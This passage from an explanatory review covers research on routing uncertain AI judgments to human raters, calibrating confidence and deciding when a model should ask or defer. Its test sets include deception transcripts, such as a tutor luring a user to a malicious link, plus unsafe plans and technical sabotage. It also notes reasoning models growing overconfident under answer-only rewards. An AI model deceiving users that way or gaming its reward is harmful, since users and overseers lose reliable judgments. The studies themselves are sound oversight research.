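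A different method split each question into about nine smaller ones and gave people those on which the model's confidence was below 0.8. This seemed to help with factual questions that needed several separate searches, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model split the task into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

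All the participants were lay people, and experts might have corrected far more of the model's mistakes on graduate-level science. The study also tested only one model, which newer ones have since surpassed. Participants could consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of their answers may have repeated an AI's mistakes.

### Why fact-checking worked better

An earlier study at Google DeepMind found a clearer benefit on a single task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI searched the web and produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its confidence was the share of these verdicts that matched the majority verdict.

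The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. When people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the team was right on 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of about 30 correct verdicts. The researchers chose 0.62 by looking at the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but the team also beat the AI with a range of other cut-offs.

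Routing by confidence worked here because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about. The same thing happened on the factual questions in Xu and colleagues' study. On the 20 FACTS Search test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people were right 45% of the time and the model 30%. The human-AI team gained 1.6 percentage points on the whole FACTS Search set, the same as in the DeepMind study. A person who can search the web may find a fact that the model missed, whereas people and models often both get hard science questions wrong.

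Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of AI help on the doubtful sentences. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked best. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

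When people saw only the evidence, the team reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because this round came after the unassisted one and drew on the same pool of people. In a later round, the team reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. By then, showing people the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

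### Newer models and more ways to choose

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger test with Claude Sonnet, Gemini and 416 lay raters. Its 3,957 questions included unsafe plans, deceptive behaviour and cultural knowledge. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of them, so a perfect rejector would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0% by sending those questions to people. The researchers deliberately chose question sets on which models still made many mistakes, so the possible gain on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

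Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence score, recalibration method and human-AI pairing, the team averaged 0.3 percentage points below its better member, even when the best routing rule for each combination was chosen using the test results.

Sonnet's stated confidence was somewhat useful for ranking its answers, with an AUROC of 0.73. Recalibration lowered the ECE over all questions combined, but the ECE within individual sets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Miscalibration of that size could still cause errors in a rule that compares the model's confidence with a person's.

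Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by their content. They turned the patterns from the earlier study into written instructions, such as sending questions about social manipulation to people and those about technical sabotage to the AI, and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them. On average, this made no clear difference to accuracy compared with using the AI alone. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points on one deception set but lowered it by 6.9 points on cultural questions.

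A rejector trained on past human and AI answers was closer to learning to defer. It used the internal features of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to predict whether a person or the AI would do better on each question. Routing questions this way beat both the people alone and the AI alone on only two of the eight sets, by 3.8 and 0.8 points. The rejector had 794 training questions, very few for such varied material.

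As before, people's mistakes were more like the model's when they saw suggestions. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% after seeing up to three suggested answers. The researchers can't show that they assigned participants to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

Adding a person could still have raised accuracy more than adding a second model. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have given the right answer to 74.9% of the test questions, compared with at least 78.1% for choosing perfectly between either model's answers and people's.

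### Guaranteed agreement with people

Even without predicting when a person would do better, a system may be able to limit how often the model's accepted answers disagree with human opinion. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that judge which of two texts is better. The method tests confidence cut-offs in much the same way as Learn then Test, so that the accepted judgments agree with people at a chosen rate.

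In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement. Accepting every GPT-4 judgment with confidence above 0.90, as if confidence were a true probability, met the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The tested cut-offs met it in 90.8% of splits, but the system then judged only 55.7% of the pairs.

The confidence score came from simulated annotators. The researchers showed the model a few choices by each of five people, had it judge the new pair once for each person, and averaged the results. A cheap model judged first, and the system passed pairs with low confidence scores to stronger models. If the strongest model's score was also low, the system abstained. It did not send the remaining pairs to people, although a designer could add that step.

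A judge's confidence can also come from a bias, such as favoring whichever text comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore asks for each judgment twice, with the texts in both orders, and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives text A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and the system will probably abstain.

Their rule gives each cut-off a score based on the labelled data. With a limit of 10% errors, each correct accepted judgment adds 0.1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. A cut-off passes if its score is at least 1, which allows 99 errors among 1,000 accepted judgments. This is less strict than the method of Jung and colleagues, because it limits the error rate on average over possible sets of labelled data, without a high-probability guarantee for the particular set in use. In return, it accepted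 up to 2.4 times as many judgments as simpler methods under the same limit.

These guarantees are about agreement with human preferences. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers a newer guarantee of this kind, warns against treating them as guarantees of correctness. If most people prefer a fluent but false answer, a judge that also prefers it counts as right.

### Better scores from reasoning models

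Developers often train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by rewarding correct final answers. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a sound solution, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the resulting models as systematically overconfident.

One remedy is to make the reward also depend on the stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) does this with the Brier score. If a model is right 60% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Stating 0.6 gives 0.24, the lowest possible, so training favours the accurate confidence. The method also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, separately from its confidence in the answer.

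Models that write their confidence as text tend to use only a few values, which creates ties like those from histogram binning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* takes the score from the probabilities that the model gives to two special tokens, so the score can vary smoothly. In tests on mathematics and programming, this improved calibration, accuracy and selective prediction. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the same narrow range by first training the model to use many confidence levels, because later rewards can't reinforce a level that the model never outputs.

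The mathematical guarantee for Zollo and colleagues' agreement-based score covers only how often the model would repeat its answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time would get a high score.

### Decide, ask or defer

A model may also be unsure because it lacks a piece of information that someone could easily supply. Imagine two patients for whom a model's best diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. A wrong diagnosis costs 1, sending the patient to a doctor costs 0.25 in total, and asking the patient a question costs 0.05. For the first patient, one question about a recent medicine would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis to 95%. For the second, no available question would help. The average costs are:

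| Patient | Diagnose now | Ask, then take the better option | Defer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question would help | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No question would help | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The model should ask the first patient and defer the second to a person. A system that can only answer or abstain would abstain on both, without recording the difference between them. Better calibration wouldn't distinguish them either, because 60% is the correct confidence for both. The system also has to estimate how much each patient's answer would change that confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) similarly lets an uncertain model judge look for evidence before it abstains.

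Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how three language models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for more evidence and deferring. They made 200 cases from 50 artificial patient records by using each record four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its evidence revealed. They didn't tell the models how much was hidden. A model that asked could see one hidden item of its choice, and then had to diagnose or defer.

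At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B asked in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and still asked in half of the cases when it had all of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence.

Qwen gave a diagnosis more often after seeing the item it had asked for (67.6% of the time) than after seeing a random item (57.1%), but its diagnoses were not clearly more accurate. Of the diagnoses it gave, 64.8% were correct with requested items and 66.7% with random ones.

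Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's choices with those it made when it could only diagnose or abstain. When it could also ask for more evidence, it avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, and 15 of its 63 abstentions became correct diagnoses. But it lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses and made enough new mistakes that its overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. Up to 25 of the lost diagnoses may come from cases in which Qwen asked for evidence that didn't exist, which the test left without a diagnosis. A system in real use could tell the model that no more evidence was available and let it choose again.

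The patient records include the correct diagnosis but not the correct action, so the study can show that the models differ in when they ask, but not which of them asks at the right time.
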